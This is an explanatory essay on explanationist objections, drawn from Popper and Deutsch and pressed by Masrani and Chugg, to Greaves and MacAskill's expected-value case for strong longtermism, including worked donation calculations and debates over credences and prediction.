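# Explanationist Objections to Expected-Value Reasoning About the Long-Term Future

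## Expected value, credences and the case for longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is one of the most important things people can do now. Its best-known philosophical defence rests on expected value, which is calculated by weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Explanationists object to the probabilities. Drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, they hold that a probability deserves weight in a decision only if data or a good explanation supports it, and that nobody has either for human affairs thousands or millions of years from now. If they are right, much of the published reasoning about the far future, and about human extinction caused by AI, multiplies large quantities by meaningless numbers. Their main opponents are Bayesians, who think a rational person has some probability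 for such things whether or not she writes it down.

### Expected value and credence

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose a lifeboat crew can reach only one of two wrecks. At the first, they will certainly save 3 people. At the second, they have a 10 percent chance of saving 50 people and will otherwise save nobody. The expected values are 3 lives and 0.1 × 50 = 5 lives, so a crew that maximises expected value goes to the second wreck, even though it will probably save nobody. If the chance of success there were 5 percent, the expected value would be only 2.5 lives, and the crew would go to the first wreck instead. The two options are equal at 6 percent, so the choice depends on whether the true probability is above or below that figure.

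If the crew has logged 400 similar wrecks and got people off 40 of them, the 10 percent came from that record. If this kind of wreck is new to them, the coxswain has to judge, and her judgement is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Bayesians hold that rational beliefs are credences that obey the probability axioms and that people should update them on evidence by Bayes' theorem. In its simplest form, the theorem multiplies the old odds by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the coxswain starts at 10 percent (odds of 1 to 9) and then picks up a radio signal that is three times as likely if a rescue is possible than if it is not. Her odds become 3 to 9, which is 25 percent. The theorem determines how much she should change her credence but not what her initial credence should be, and for the far future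 very little evidence arrives that could change anyone's initial credence.

### Three readings of a probability

People who write "the probability is 10 percent" may mean a frequency or a physical chance, which is a fact about things like wrecks, dice or atoms. They may instead mean a credence, which is someone's state of belief, or just a modelling assumption, which is a number used because it helps with the task.

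Masrani (2021), in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, distinguishes three interpretations of the longtermist claim that the future is vast in expectation. The objective interpretation ascribes a property to the future itself, while the subjective one concerns what a rational agent should believe on the available evidence. Masrani prefers an instrumentalist interpretation, under which the claim means only that the assumption is useful for reaching some goal. He gives a die a one-in-six chance of landing on 4 because that assumption works, and he would consider a different probability if the die were dropping into sand.

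The dispute depends on whether a person may decline to assign a probability. If probabilities are frequencies, some questions have no probability to give. An instrumentalist, who treats probabilities as a tool, can stop using them when they no longer help. A strict Bayesian cannot decline, because she holds that anyone who acts is acting on some credence.

### Deep uncertainty and existential risk

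Economists argued about cases where probabilities are hard to assign long before longtermism existed. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight used "risk" only for situations where people can calculate a probability or estimate it from past records, as a fire insurer does. He called the rest "uncertainty", and his typical example was a business decision with no similar cases to count. John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* in the same year and argued that some probabilities have no numerical value at all. In 1937 he wrote "We simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead.

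The policy analysts Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, writing for the RAND Corporation in 2003, later defined uncertainty as deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that links actions to results, the probabilities of its main inputs, or the value of the outcomes. Disagreement about values is a separate problem from the one the explanationists raise. For their purposes, uncertainty is deep when neither data nor an accepted model fixes the probabilities, and when the list of possible outcomes may be incomplete.

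Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, for instance through a tyranny that never ends. Some existential risks, such as asteroid impacts, are not deeply uncertain, because astronomers can count asteroids and craters. There are no comparable data for a catastrophe caused by a technology that nobody has built yet.

### Greaves and MacAskill's argument

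Strong longtermism is the view that, in the most important decisions, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill make the standard case for it in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a working paper first released in 2019.

They begin by estimating the number of future lives. If civilisation has a 1 percent chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with 10 billion people in each century, the expected number is 10 million centuries × 10 billion people × 0.01, or 10¹⁵. They consider this estimate cautious because it leaves out settlement of other planets.

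Their next premise is that a benefit counts equally whenever it occurs. The argument depends heavily on this premise. If future well-being were discounted by even 1 percent a year, everything after the first century would carry only a little over a third of the total weight. But few moral philosophers defend such a discount, and the explanationists do not rely on one.

Now compare two actions. Let ΔS be the average difference they make per year over the next t years, and ΔL the average difference per year from then until the end at T. The total difference is

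t·ΔS + (T − t)·ΔL

If t is 100 years and the expected future after t is 10 million years, total long-term effects match total short-term effects even when ΔL, the average effect per year after t, is only a hundred-thousandth of ΔS, the average per year before it. Greaves and MacAskill call this a very low bar.

The bar is low only if effects last. Most do not, at least not in a foreseeable direction, and in 2019 Greaves and MacAskill thought this the most serious objection to their view. They answer that the world can enter states that it tends not to leave. Extinction is the obvious example. Others might be a world government with no rivals, or rule by a very capable AI whose goals nobody can change. An action that makes a good lasting state more probable than a bad one has effects that do not fade. This step makes the argument depend on an unusual kind of probability, the change that one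 grant makes to the chance of something that has never happened.

### Shivani's $10,000

Their worked example is an imaginary donor, Shivani, who has $10,000 and wants to do as much good with it as she can. She puts the probability of a transition to a world government in the next century at 1 percent. She thinks that $1 billion of well-aimed grants would raise well-being in the average life under that government by 0.1 percent, with a 0.1 percent chance that the improvement lasts until civilisation ends. Then:

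- 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁸, the expected gain from $1 billion as a share of the future's whole value
- 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁵ lives = 10 million lives
- $10,000 is a hundred-thousandth of $1 billion, which leaves 100 lives

Malaria nets save one life per $3,500, so the same $10,000 would save 2.9 people. The longtermist gift wins by a factor of 35.

Dividing the 100 lives by 10¹⁵ shows that Shivani's gift has to be worth as much as a shift of 10⁻¹³, or one in ten trillion, in the probability that humanity gets its future at all. This shift is only an equivalent, since she is buying something more like a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the future 0.1 percent better. The gift would do only as much good as the nets if the equivalent shift were 2.9 lives divided by 10¹⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. A donor could not learn from any record or experiment whether her gift falls above or below that threshold.

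A modest change in her inputs would reverse the conclusion. Had Shivani started from 0.3, 0.03 and 0.03 percent instead of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 percent, she would have got 2.7 lives and should have bought nets. The objection is that no one has a reason to prefer the higher inputs to the lower ones.

In *A case against strong longtermism*, Masrani put it more bluntly to the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing the most effective ways of doing good. He accused Greaves and MacAskill of equating "made up numbers" with real data, and proposed comparing subjective probabilities only with each other. One commenter answered that Greaves and MacAskill had probably simplified the example for academic philosophers, and that nobody should choose projects by literally computing expected future lives. Ben Chugg, Masrani's ally, replied that he had not read it as a toy example, and that a large foundation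 was already putting millions into AI safety.

Masrani's contrast holds, but it is less sharp than he suggests. The $3,500 is the median output of a model built by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The model adjusts for how a donation changes what other funders do, and it involves judgement too. A better argument for the critics is that GiveWell can find out that its estimate was wrong, by running another trial or counting deaths again, while Shivani has no way to find out that hers was.

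The case for longtermism can survive the fragility of this one calculation. The 2019 paper has a second example, in which $1 billion cuts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001 percent. On the same assumptions, Shivani's $10,000 would save 100,000 lives in expectation, and that estimate would have to be 35,000 times too high for bed nets to match it. Greaves and MacAskill grant that people can dispute any of these figures, but they say they need only one course of action with a non-minuscule chance of a lasting effect.

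### How the figures changed

Critics still quote the 100 lives, but the sum belongs to the 2019 version. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, dropped the world-government calculation, raised the cost of saving a life with nets to $4,000, and replaced the single figure of 10¹⁵ with three: a main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, a low one of 10¹⁸ and a restricted one of 10¹⁴. A version of the paper has since become a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). The 2021 results, in expected lives saved per $100, are these:

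| Use of the money | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Past asteroid tracking (NASA's Spaceguard Survey) | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The figures in the first column are large because of scenarios that nobody has data on. As Greaves and MacAskill say, the largest scenario in which a person has any credence tends to drive the total. For example, a 0.01 percent credence in settling the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives on its own. The restricted estimate gives such scenarios no credence. A sceptic should look at that column, where AI is the only project still open to donors that beats bed nets.

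Of the five rows, the AI row has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion would prevent 1 percent of the cases. They admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for such estimates, and they rely on surveys in which experts gave higher probabilities of catastrophe. So a longtermist who falls back on a modest estimate of the future's size bases nearly the whole case on a probability that the explanationists would refuse to use.

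If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, the AI safety estimate would have to be 4,000 times too high before bed nets had the higher expected value. Greaves and MacAskill describe credences that would favour nets, but call them unreasonable in combination. They are a 0.001 percent chance of catastrophe, and $1 billion of spending that removes only 0.001 percent of that chance. A Bayesian can debate whether this combination is unreasonable, but an explanationist asks what "unreasonable" could mean when neither set of numbers has any basis.

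They also consider the possibility that the list of outcomes is incomplete. They suggest that a longtermist in the Middle Ages might have backed the violent spread of Christianity because he would never have thought of the benefits of science. They reply that a decision-maker can add a catch-all entry for everything she has not thought of, and that a decision may be rational given what she knew even if it looks foolish later. This lets her keep using the expected-value framework, but it doesn't help her decide how much probability to give the catch-all or whether the outcomes in it are good or bad.

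The explanationist objection is easy to confuse with another objection to the same argument, the objection to fanaticism. Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but many people would still refuse it. Philosophers call the willingness to take such bets fanaticism. Someone who objects to fanaticism accepts the one-in-a-trillion probability but doubts that it should govern the choice, while an explanationist questions how that probability was arrived at.

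### Who raised the objection

This form of the objection comes more from followers of Popper than from academic decision theory. Deutsch supplied the account of explanation and the charge that forecasts without an explanation are prophecy. Masrani, then a graduate student in machine learning at the University of British Columbia, and Chugg used these ideas against longtermism in a podcast and in a series of essays from December 2020 onwards. The label "explanationist" is borrowed from academic epistemology, where it refers to the view that a belief is justified by how well it explains the evidence or is explained by it. The label fits awkwardly because Popper denied that beliefs are ever justified. In his 2021 reply to the forum, Masrani calls his own view of probability instrumentalist and does not use the word "explanationist".

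## Good explanations, prediction and prophecy

Explanationists need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones, since they use the difference to decide which probabilities to take seriously. Deutsch's test is whether an explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily change its details and still account for the same facts.

### Persephone and the tilted Earth

In his 2009 talk *A new way to explain explanation*, Deutsch compared two explanations of the seasons. In the Greek myth, Hades, god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone, goddess of spring, and frees her only under a marriage contract that forces her to return to him every year. Her mother Demeter, goddess of the earth, grieves and makes the land cold. That accounts for winter, but so would almost any other story about a yearly event. In a variant Deutsch made up, Persephone escapes and returns each spring for revenge,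 cooling the underworld with spring air and driving its heat up to the surface. The two versions contradict each other on most points, and nothing about the seasons favours either.

The myth also fails a test. If Demeter's grief caused winter, winter would come to the whole Earth at once, yet Australia is warmest when Greece is coldest. But Deutsch thinks this discovery would have taught the Greeks very little about the seasons, because they could have kept the story by adding that Demeter pushes warmth away from herself and into the other hemisphere. So he does not think testability is what made science different, since a crank's prediction that the sun will go out next Tuesday is testable too.

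In the modern explanation, the Earth spins on a tilted axis that keeps pointing in the same direction, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. The details of this account have work to do outside the seasons. The tilt is about 23.4 degrees, and for Athens, at 38 degrees north, that gives the height of the midday sun above the horizon:

- at midsummer, 90 − 38 + 23.4 = 75.4 degrees
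- at midwinter, 90 − 38 − 23.4 = 28.6 degrees

The same 23.4-degree tilt determines where the midnight sun begins, at 90 − 23.4 = 66.6 degrees north. If a defender of the theory reduced the tilt to 10 degrees to get milder seasons, the theory would get the sun's height over Athens wrong by more than 13 degrees at both solstices, and it would wrongly predict that northern Norway has no midnight sun. No tilt would give both hemispheres summer at the same time.

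This matters for forecasting because some theories hold far outside the observations that prompted them. Deutsch calls this "reach". *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (Elton, 2020) summarises him as attributing it to theories being hard to vary. In *Against Bayesianism*, a 2022 interview on Walker's podcast, Deutsch gave an example from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*. Verne argued that there must be land at the South Pole because the southern ocean is full of icebergs, icebergs come from glaciers, and glaciers form on land. He did not need to count how often unexplored regions had turned out to contain continents.

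### Hard to vary by what standard?

Walker put this question to Deutsch, who answered that an explanation is hard to vary when the rivals that people have proposed, or seem about to propose, have failed along with the assumptions behind them. A flat-earther could say that the Earth only looks round because light travels in curves, but that would undermine many other explanations that depend on how light travels, and he has nothing to replace them with. Deutsch grants that the flat-earther might still be right, but he doesn't think anyone should act on that possibility, any more than they should walk onto a motorway because the approaching cars might be a hologram.

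On this account, nobody can measure how hard an explanation is to vary by inspecting that explanation alone. Elton explored how hardness to vary relates to more formal principles in deep learning, but Deutsch's own standard is the state of an argument at a given time. This is awkward for explanationists, because two well-informed people can disagree about whether a rival explanation has really failed, and no procedure will settle it for them. Explanationists make much the same complaint about credences. Their partial answer is that people who disagree about the tilt of the Earth can point to evidence such as shadows and sunsets, while two donors who put the chance of a lasting world government at 1 percent and 0.3 percent may have no evidence to point to.

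Deutsch's advice about the motorway is also harder to apply to risk than it looks. A householder buys fire insurance even though everything suggests her house won't burn down this year. Deutsch could reply that she is acting on a good explanation of how often houses catch fire, and that this explanation looks true. That is a fair reply, but it means his advice doesn't help her decide how much to pay for protection against a danger whose frequency nobody can explain, as is the case with many proposed existential risks.

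Ngo, in *Deutsch and Yudkowsky on scientific explanation*, suspects that the criterion is simplicity under another name. It requires every part of an explanation to be necessary, which is roughly what people mean by simplicity. Deutsch denies that he means simplicity, since "the gods did it" is very simple and explains nothing. Ngo replies with an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who defends Bayesian reasoning, that the divine theory is simple only while it predicts nothing in particular. A version that gave the date of the first frost in Athens for each of the last fifty years would have to specify what the gods wanted each year, so it would be about as long as the list of dates.

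Preferring simpler explanations works well against the Persephone myth, where the contract and the kidnapping add length but no predictions. It works less well against "everyone always acts out of self-interest", which is short and has no idle details. The problem with that claim is that a defender can fit it to any behaviour, whether a miser's or that of a man who gives away his fortune. A Bayesian can object to this too, because someone who allows for every outcome has given little probability to the one that happened. So simplicity alone doesn't reproduce Deutsch's verdicts, but simplicity together with a demand for definite predictions comes close.

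If Ngo is right, Deutsch's idea is less original, but forecasts about the far future are no more credible. A forecast for the year one million that anyone can rewrite at will is bad by Deutsch's standard and by the standard of simplicity. Ngo's view would still weaken the explanationist's position, because simplicity comes in degrees and a Bayesian can use it to lower a theory's starting probability. A poor explanation would then be a reason to give a number less weight, while the explanationist wants to give it none.

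Ngo also objects to Deutsch's demand for underlying mechanisms. Newton's law of gravity was a great theory even though he did not explain why gravity follows an inverse-square law. Scientists often accept a theory that only predicts and find the mechanism later. But Newton's law is very hard to vary. If gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.1 instead of 2, the long axis of a planet's nearly circular orbit would rotate by about 19 degrees on every circuit, and astronomers would have noticed. So Deutsch can count the law as a good explanation of the planets' movements while admitting that gravity itself still needed explaining.

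### Prediction, prophecy and base rates

Walker suggested that legitimate predictions rely on good explanations and prophecies do not. Deutsch answered "Exactly", and added that a prediction based on a good explanation is still a guess whose rivals have failed criticism, not justified knowledge. Here he follows critical rationalism, Popper's view that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism and that evidence never justifies a theory or makes it probable.

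The rule covers statistics too. Deutsch says that someone who expects a trend to continue, without a hard-to-vary account of its cause, might as well say that a wizard did it. This is too strict a condition on useful prediction. Babylonian astronomers made useful predictions of eclipses from a cycle of 223 lunar months in their records, without knowing about the orbits that produce it. Deutsch could reply that they were lucky, since Bertrand Russell's chicken is also fed every morning until the farmer wrings its neck. A more defensible version of the rule is that nobody can tell from a record alone when it will stop being a guide. This was less of a problem for the Babylonians because they were looking only a few years ahead and could check their results.

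Walker then described the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and asked whether people should use "base rates like that" to estimate such risks and decide which to address. Deutsch replied, "Basically, absolutely not," but allowed an exception for probabilities that come out of good explanations. He said that Ord's book, which he had not finished, contained many good arguments and proposals, but that some of it was lost "behind the mist of prophecy".

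The question was not quite fair to Ord, because his one in six is not a base rate. A base rate is a frequency in a reference class, the set of past cases to which a new event belongs. There are no past human extinctions to count, and most of Ord's figure comes from his own judgement about dangers that people create. Deutsch would reject the figure whether it was a frequency or a judgement. Later in the interview he said that people can use frequencies to predict probabilities if they have a good explanation of the underlying physical process, but that frequencies are usually misleading, "especially when something important depends on it".

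#### Asteroids from near and far

Deutsch's example of a legitimate probability is the chance that an object from the asteroid belt will strike the Earth within a thousand years. Astronomers can calculate it because they understand the orbits. He told Walker that there is no way to estimate the probability for an object from the Oort cloud, the distant shell of icy bodies around the solar system, or from elsewhere in the galaxy.

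Deutsch divides probabilities into those that people can know and those that they cannot, but the Oort cloud is a poor example of the second kind. No telescope has observed the cloud itself. Jan Oort inferred it in 1950 from the orbits of comets arriving from very far away, so the evidence for the cloud is also evidence of how often bodies from it come near the sun. Astronomers can combine that rate with the size of the Earth to get a rough chance of a collision. Craters on the Moon also limit how common large impacts can have been from all sources, including unknown ones. These estimates are less precise than the ones for the asteroid belt, partly because a passing star could dislodge a burst of comets, but they are still better than none. Deutsch's example therefore suggests that explanations support numbers to varying degrees.

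Even for asteroids, astronomers can calculate only the chance of an impact if nobody interferes. Deutsch says that people might one day have a reason to move Mars, and he wants them to learn how to fend off asteroids. Whether an asteroid hits the Earth in the next thousand years therefore depends on knowledge that nobody has yet, which by his own account should make it unpredictable. But a government deciding whether to pay for asteroid defences needs to know the chance of an impact without them.

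Deutsch thinks humanity should prepare even for the objects he calls incalculable. He told Walker that if one came from an unexpected direction, humanity would regret having no fleet of nuclear-powered spaceships, and that people should at least be creating the knowledge to build such a fleet. This is a sensible attitude to a danger with no known probability, but a finance minister couldn't use it to decide how much money to move from vaccine research to such preparations.

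#### A prophecy of his own

Deutsch has not always followed the rule himself. When Walker asked him about a passage on human immortality in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch could not remember the wording. He said that if he had written that humans are going to solve the problem within some number of years, that was a prophecy and a mistake. He said "I expect this to happen" would have been acceptable, provided that he was reporting his own conjecture and not making a prediction.

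*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay that tries to reconcile Deutsch's views with Bayesian ones, quotes his claim that illness and old age are going to be cured soon, "certainly within the next few ...". This claim is prophecy by the standard that he gave Walker.

He does have an explanation for part of it. No known law of nature limits the human lifespan, and the processes that kill people are physical faults that someone with enough knowledge could repair. This supports the claim that a cure for ageing is possible, but it gives no reason to expect one within three lifetimes rather than thirty. Arguments about existential risk can have the same gap when someone explains how a catastrophe could happen and then gives it a probability that does not follow from the explanation.

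The distinction between "I expect" and "I predict" is harder to defend. Suppose a philanthropist reads the passage and asks Deutsch whether to fund ageing research. If his expectation should affect her decision, a Bayesian will say that he has a credence he has declined to write down. If it should not, it is hard to see why he would mention it.

### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

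Deutsch has a more general reason for distrusting forecasts about civilisation, which he explained to Walker with the example of energy. In 1900 radioactivity was a very recent discovery, and nobody knew that it could be a source of power. A forecaster could not have included nuclear power in his account of the twentieth century, because describing it required a discovery that nobody had yet made. Even if he had somehow known that nuclear power was coming, he might have concluded that people would burn much less fossil fuel by the middle of the century and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the atmosphere. He would have been wrong because he could not have foreseen an environmental movement that turned people against nuclear power.

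The argument behind the example is Popper's. He stated it in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, from which *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the book, quotes at length. The part that concerns forecasting is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
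3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.

Popper argued against historicism, his name for theories such as Marx's, in which history moves by its own laws towards a fixed end. He concluded that no scientific theory of historical development could support forecasts of history's course, and that historicism therefore fails.

Few people would dispute the first premise after a century of antibiotics and nuclear weapons. In support of the second, Popper wrote that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He thought this convincing but did not call it a proof. He said he had a proof elsewhere, which appeared in *The Open Universe* in 1982. There he argued that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. For example, a computer could print tomorrow's result today only by doing tomorrow's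 work today, and it would then have reached the result rather than predicted it.

Masrani builds his case on this argument in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. He writes that Popper proved in 1957 that it is impossible to predict the future of humanity, and that scholars at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, insisted on trying anyway. But Popper ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge might influence them. In the same preface, he said he had not refuted "every kind of social prediction". Economists, for instance, could still test a theory by predicting what would happen under stated conditions.

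#### Eclipses and revolutions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, most scientific predictions are conditional: "If X takes place, then Y will take place." Popper used "prophecy" for unconditional statements that Y will take place, a more neutral use of the word than Deutsch's. An astronomer who announces the date of an eclipse is making a sound prophecy in this sense, which she derives from conditional laws and the information that their conditions hold. Popper thought that people could make such prophecies for the long term only about systems that are well isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system is close to being one, but human society is not.

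Popper also warned against confusing laws with trends. A trend depends on the conditions that produced it and can reverse when they change. Greaves and MacAskill's early estimate of 10¹⁵ future lives projects a steady population for ten million centuries, although human society is neither isolated nor stationary. Popper's argument does not show whether the 1 percent chance they gave that future is too high or too low, but it explains why historical population figures could not settle the question.

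The history of climate science illustrates the difference between his two kinds of statement better than nuclear power does. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 degrees Celsius. Modern estimates centre on about 3 degrees, so his figure was too high, but he had the direction and rough size of the effect right more than a century in advance. He also calculated that the carbon dioxide would take thousands of years to build up if people went on burning coal at the rate of the 1890s. The conditional prediction about warming has lasted because it depended on physics, while the time scale was wrong within a few decades because it depended on what people would invent and want.

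### What follows from Popper's argument

Popper's second premise concerns the content of discoveries. Explanationists need more than that to conclude that nobody can put a probability on the broad outcome of history.

A result that nobody can know in advance can still have a well-founded probability. Each drug trial produces knowledge that nobody had before, yet somewhat more than half of the drugs that reach the final stage of testing get through it, and investors use that figure sensibly. An explanationist will answer that drug companies have a long record and a stable process, while forecasters of the far future have neither. That may be right, but it is a different argument from Popper's. It assumes that a number without data or an explanation behind it is worth nothing, and no fact about the growth of knowledge establishes that.

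Explanations can also support broad forecasts. A forecaster in 1900 could have predicted that the world would use far more energy by 2000, because most people were poor and would want heat, light and transport as soon as they could afford them. He didn't need to know about nuclear reactors, and he would have been right, since world energy use rose roughly tenfold.

Deutsch himself praised a forecast of this sort to Walker. He admired *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, by the dissident Andrei Amalrik, because it explained why the Soviet system could not last. Deutsch said that it was only five years out, or seven if one counts to the formal end of the Soviet Union in 1991. Amalrik was roughly right about the outcome, but he expected a war with China to bring it about, and no such war came. One success among the many failed forecasts of the period doesn't prove that he had a reliable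 method. Still, Deutsch can't easily count the book as explanatory reasoning while holding that the future of a modern society is unpredictable in principle.

Deutsch also makes a broad claim about the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventions to balls that people draw from an urn, where a black ball would destroy civilisation. Deutsch told Walker that the comparison is mistaken because every white ball reduces the number of black ones. In his view, new knowledge, above all fundamental knowledge, protects people against dangers they have not yet discovered, so they should draw faster. He supports this with the history of past civilisations, all of which he thinks a little more knowledge of things like hygiene or irrigation would have saved. He may be right about them, but anyone who accepts his account is reasoning about the general effect of discoveries without knowing what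 they will be. Deutsch gives the direction of that effect but not its size, and perhaps an argument this general cannot support more.

#### Conditional predictions over long periods

Since Popper allowed conditional predictions, a longtermist can try to restate her claims in that form. She can say that if a pathogen with certain properties escapes and nobody has a vaccine, a given share of the population will die, and that better ventilation would reduce that share. This does not require her to prophesy that a pandemic will kill everyone. Someone choosing between policies needs such predictions anyway, because she has to compare what would happen if she acted with what would happen if she did not.

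Restating a forecast as a conditional claim works best when the chain from action to result is short. A claim about the effect of ventilation on an outbreak needs only a few conditions, and experiments can check many of them. To claim that a grant made today will improve life in a million years, a longtermist has to add that nobody in the meantime will discover anything that cancels the effect or would have produced it anyway. That condition is itself a prediction about future knowledge, which she was trying to avoid making.

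#### Extinction and other lasting states

Extinction is a special case because it ends the growth of human knowledge. If everyone dies this century, no later human discovery will change the result, so Popper's argument gives no reason to doubt that extinction would last. The prediction that there would then be no people in the year one million is about as safe as a prediction can be. Deutsch came close to making this exception when he told Walker that in a dynamic society the future is opaque "given that your society is going to survive".

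It does give reasons to doubt the other numbers in the calculation. The probability of extinction depends on weapons and defences that nobody has invented yet. The size of the loss depends on how many people would otherwise have lived and how well, and new knowledge would affect that in every century. A longtermist can therefore be confident that extinction is permanent without having a good estimate of its probability or of the loss.

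Shivani, the imaginary donor in Greaves and MacAskill's argument, cannot have the same confidence about the other lasting states it describes. She gave a 0.1 percent chance that an improvement to a world government would last until the end of civilisation. The people living under that government would keep having ideas, including about how to govern themselves, so her estimate is a guess about what they will fail to think of, or decline to try, for as long as there are people.

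## The argument that probabilities without explanations are empty

Popper's argument does not forbid probabilities, because someone who cannot foresee a discovery may still be able to give sensible odds on its results. Masrani and Chugg therefore need a claim about probability as well. They never set their case out in numbered steps, but it amounts to this:

1. A probability is worth using only if data or a theory constrains it.
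2. For the far future of human society there are no data, and nobody can have a theory.
3. So nothing constrains a probability about the far future, and anyone can set it to whatever value she likes.
4. Multiplying such a number by a vast payoff gives a product that is just as unconstrained.
5. So it is a mistake to compare that product with a measured result, such as the number of lives that bed nets save.

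### Data, theories and guesses

Masrani (2020), in *against longtermism*, contrasts Shivani with engineers who want a robot to walk across a room. The engineers measure their probabilities, choose utilities that suit the task, and let the robot learn the consequences of its movements by bumping into walls. Shivani can't learn from her mistakes in this way, because the future she is trying to improve won't arrive in time for her to correct them.

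Masrani gives the strictest version of the requirement in *Probabilities Without Measurements*, where he says that the probability calculus always needs a dataset. He asks what number a person would give for the chance of burning her mouth if she drinks tea. She could count the times it has happened, but then she would be using measurements, and calling the result a credence would add nothing. Yet most tea drinkers have never counted and still know that the chance is well below a half and well above one in a billion. Their vague memories of drinking many cups of tea are evidence of a kind, but not a dataset.

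Masrani, in *A response to the EA forum*, loosens the requirement by accepting a physical theory, such as statistical mechanics, in place of data. He needs this exception because people know the odds for a new die before anyone has thrown it. But he thinks Popper's argument rules out any such theory of humanity's future. He also extends that argument from definite predictions to probabilistic ones, because a forecaster would have to assign probabilities to events she cannot yet describe.

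To show how far the numbers can move, Chugg (2020), in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, imagines one person who thinks that work on AI safety will cut existential risk by 5 percent and another who says 10⁻¹⁹ percent. He sees no way to decide between them. If the lower estimate makes the work look worthless, an advocate can raise the number of future people instead, perhaps to the 10⁶⁴ that Chugg attributes to Bostrom. Suppose that each percentage is the effect of spending $1 billion, as in Greaves and MacAskill's AI example from 2019. A gift of $10,000 would then save this many lives in expectation:

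| Cut in risk from $1 billion | 10¹⁵ future people | 10⁶⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 million | 5 × 10⁵⁷ |
| 0.001% (the 2019 figure) | 100,000 | 10⁵⁴ |
| 10⁻¹⁹% | 0.00000000001 | 10³⁸ |

Probably nobody believes most of these combinations. Chugg's complaint is that no observation rules them out.

Masrani suspects that the words "in expectation" let longtermists admit to being very unsure about the next billion years and then state a single expected value, as if the uncertainty had gone away. But someone can state an expected value and still be unsure of the outcome. The lifeboat crew who sail to the second wreck for an expected 5 lives, for example, know that they will probably save nobody.

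Freitas-Groff (2020), in *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism*, calls this part of the essay "off-base". In the forum thread under Masrani's post, he argued that someone who is unsure of a probability can average over the values it might have. If she thinks 1 percent and 0.01 percent are equally likely to be right, she should use 0.505 percent. Her uncertainty would then undermine longtermism only if the probabilities tended to be very low in the cases where the future is large. This answers the point about expected values, but it won't satisfy anyone who wanted data, because the equal weighting is itself unsupported.

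### Meaningless, arbitrary or unjustified

Masrani and Chugg argue that these numbers are meaningless, that they are arbitrary, and that nobody can justify them to anyone else. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

The word "meaningless" is Masrani's. In his first essay, he bases it on a separate argument that there are infinitely many possible futures and no fixed way to divide probability among them. In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, he gives a reason more closely related to missing data. His opponent had suggested that credences are useful if they correlate with objective probabilities. Masrani replies that the future of humanity has no objective probabilities for credences to correlate with.

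A probability can have meaning without an explanation behind it. A credence describes the person who holds it, and Shivani would give her money to a different cause if hers were about a third as high. Credences can also correlate with events. If a forecaster says "70 percent" about a hundred elections and is right about seventy of them, her credences were well calibrated, whether or not elections have objective chances. And if Shivani's 1 percent had no meaning, the critics couldn't complain that it is too high.

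Chugg mainly objects that the probabilities are arbitrary. Nearly every credence is arbitrary in a weak sense, since nobody has a reason to prefer 1 percent to 1.1 percent. His argument depends on the much stronger claim that nobody has a reason to prefer 1 percent to 10⁻¹⁹ percent. One of his readers replied that the estimates are "highly uncertain rather than totally arbitrary", and pointed out that the largest estimates of the future population would fall sharply if settling space turned out to be impossible. Chugg answered that the laws of physics allow space settlement, so it is just a problem for people to solve. The reader noticed that this optimism is a reason to expect more future people.

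Chugg then conceded that a guess of between a billion and a thousand quadrillion future people is probably better than a guess of one thousand. He also thought the number would likely exceed 10 billion, though he wanted people to take such a judgement no more seriously than a ticked box on a survey. These concessions are small, but they imply that some numbers are better than others.

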